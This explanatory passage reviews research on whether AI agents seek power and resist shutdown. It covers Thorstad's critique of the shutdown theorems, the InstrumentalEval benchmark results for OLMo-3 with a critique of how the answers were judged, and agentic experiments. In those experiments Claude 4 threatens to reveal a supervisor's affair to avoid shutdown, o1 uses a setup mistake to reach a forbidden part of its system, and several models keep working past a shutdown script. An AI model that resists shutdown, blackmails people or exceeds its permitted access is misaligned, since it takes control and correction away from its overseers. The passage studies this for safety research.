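*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a companion paper by Thorstad (2026), questions how the theorems divide the world into states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states, there are three other end states, and each state's reward is drawn independently, the best state will be in Dreamland 80% of the time. Most patient agents would then enter it voluntarily.

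If this conclusion were right, it would be easy to make agents harmless. More plausibly, an agent would see the Dreamland states as nearly the same and value them alike. But then the rewards would not be independent, and the three-in-four result for ordinary shutdown also requires independent rewards, or at least redistributions that are all equally likely.

Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent's other goals could outweigh the benefit of avoiding shutdown. Since power here means the ability to achieve goals of any kind, an agent could also seek it to help people.

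A request to shut down also gives the agent information about the risk of continuing. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and values shutting down at 0. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If an urgent request from its operators raises the agent's estimate of that chance to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, so complying is better. Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning against a theorem by Elliott Thornley, in which an agent prevents shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. The reasoning works only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss, which is part of what is in dispute.

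Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models are unlikely to repeat the key-hoarding agent's mistake. He points out that GPT-4o could explain why hoarding keys would be a poor strategy. But a model can explain a mistake and still make it, and Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes fetched useless keys even though its prompt explained what keys were for. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. A model doesn't choose its own goals, so even if it understands what developers want, training may not give it those goals.

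### Worked out during a task or reinforced by training

Ngo and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent might come to seek survival or resources. In the first, the agent works out during a task that these would help. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent that can plan could reach this conclusion without having faced shutdown in training. It would also have no reason to resist shutdown once it had delivered the coffee.

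In the second, training reinforces the behaviour directly. Many tasks require resources, so training repeatedly rewards an agent for acquiring them, as it does with any skill that many tasks require. The agent might then pursue resources for their own sake, as the maze agent did with keys. Ngo and colleagues compare this to the human desire for social approval, which helped our ancestors reproduce.

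They propose this second route for resources, but it applies less easily to shutdown. In Crafter, an agent that dies loses any rewards it could have earned later in the episode, so training reinforces staying alive. A language model that learns to solve mathematics problems usually doesn't face shutdown in training, so there is no avoidance to reinforce.

The two accounts lead to different expectations:

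| | Worked out during the task | Reinforced by training |
|---|---|---|
| If survival or resources stop helping | The agent stops seeking them | The agent keeps seeking them |
| If more training tasks need resources | Little change once the agent can plan | The agent seeks resources more strongly |
| What an experiment should vary | Whether shutdown would interfere with the task | The share of training tasks that reward acquiring resources |

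To test the first account, researchers could give one model two versions of a task, one in which shutdown comes before the work is finished and one in which it comes after. They would also need evidence that the model's expectations about shutdown affect its choice, which the probes and interventions from the Sokoban studies could provide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a negative outcome.

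To test the second account, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on task mixtures that differ in the share of tasks that need resources, then test them where extra resources are useless and take time to collect. Ngo and colleagues cite a finding that comes close to such a test. In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported that language models trained to maximise their reward in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. But this doesn't show whether the models would also seek power where it didn't increase their reward.

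Training can teach an agent to delay shutdown when that earns more reward. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that lengthens the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents often learn to press it, because they can collect more coins in a longer episode.

Cullen and colleagues also trained agents with a different reward, which was highest when they collected as many coins as possible for the length of the episode without making long episodes more likely than short ones. The agents learned to do this almost perfectly, but as a result they often passed up coins that a longer episode would have brought. Staying on would have helped both groups collect more coins, but only the agents rewarded for staying on learned to prefer it.

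### One language model at sixteen stages of training

Much of the evidence about language models comes from what they write. Yufei He and colleagues published the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 prompts cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deceiving people. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to say how it would handle them, including any steps people might not notice immediately.

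Comparing finished models can't fully answer the question, because they usually differ in more than whether developers used reinforcement learning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead tested a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model went through supervised training, then DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

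| Stage | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that instrumental answers became more common early in reinforcement learning and less common later. The evidence for the early rise is weak. Most of the increase happened during DPO, before RLVR began, and the five versions tested between steps 50 and 175 averaged 37%, slightly below the level after DPO. The peak at step 200 is six answers above the post-DPO level and is the highest of 14 measurements, so it could easily be due to chance.

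The fall between supervised training and the end of RLVR is clearer. Over that period, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

Alparslan and colleagues also ran two tests on the scores themselves. Their abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, but the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect. All four values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

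In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, the rate fell from 35.5% after supervised training to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. The researchers didn't test the model in between, so we don't know whether the rate peaked along the way.

These results differ from an earlier finding cited by Ngo and colleagues. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and to keep their goals unchanged. The type of reward may explain part of the difference. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a model gains little from gathering resources or preserving itself when a program checks its answers in mathematics or code. Their study is therefore a poor test of the idea that training reinforces resource-seeking on tasks where resources help.

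### How far to trust the scores

To check GPT-4o's scores, Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of them on average, which the researchers call moderate agreement. A comparison with GPT-4o's own results is less reassuring:

| Stage | Answers that GPT-4o did not count as instrumental | Agreement between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 75.0% | 75.0% |
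| RLVR, step 200 | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| End of RLVR | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Average of all 16 versions | 68.3% | 68.8% |

The two columns are almost the same, as they would be if Gemini had counted hardly any answers as instrumental, because the judges would then disagree on almost exactly the answers that GPT-4o counted. The scores also fit this explanation. After supervised training and at the end of RLVR, the average difference between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score (0.303 and 0.224), as it would if Gemini had given every answer a 0.

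If this is right, the high agreement at the end of training is just a result of GPT-4o's lower count, so it doesn't confirm the fall in instrumental answers. The trend then depends on one judge, and Alparslan and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of the answers.

The limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per response may also have affected the trend. OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, so some responses were probably cut off before it had written what it would do. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes this reasoning longer. If that happened here, later versions would have reached the limit more often, and GPT-4o would have had fewer complete plans to judge. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the limit.

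Prompt wording is a less likely explanation, because every version of the model received the same 76 prompts. Wording could still matter if the model's sensitivity to it changed during training. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether it used openly harmful language, had a socially beneficial purpose, or presented people as obstacles. Together, these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores.

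### Models that can act on their plans

InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes. A model could describe a plan to avoid shutdown that it would never carry out, or learn not to mention one that it would carry out. This problem is especially clear with the prompts for appearing aligned, where a lower score could mean that the model reasons less about deceiving people or that it includes less of that reasoning in its answers.

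Tests in which models can act give mixed results. Lynch and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. Claude could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat was a deliberate step against shutdown, but the result doesn't establish whether Claude was protecting a task or itself.

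Ngo and colleagues cite a case involving resources, in which OpenAI's o1 model discovered a mistake in the setup of its programming environment that gave it access to a part of the system it wasn't supposed to use. It found hidden information there and used it to complete its task. This fits the view that models work out such steps as they go.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of resistance to shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, each model was told that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

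These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown, so their resistance isn't very surprising. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

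Rajamanoharan and Nanda, from Google DeepMind, investigated the same behaviour in 2025. They found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when the prompt also explained that complying meant continuing to use the command. The models also stopped resisting when the prompt said they were being shut down because they would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after learning this. The models seem instead to have resisted because they treated finishing the problems as required.
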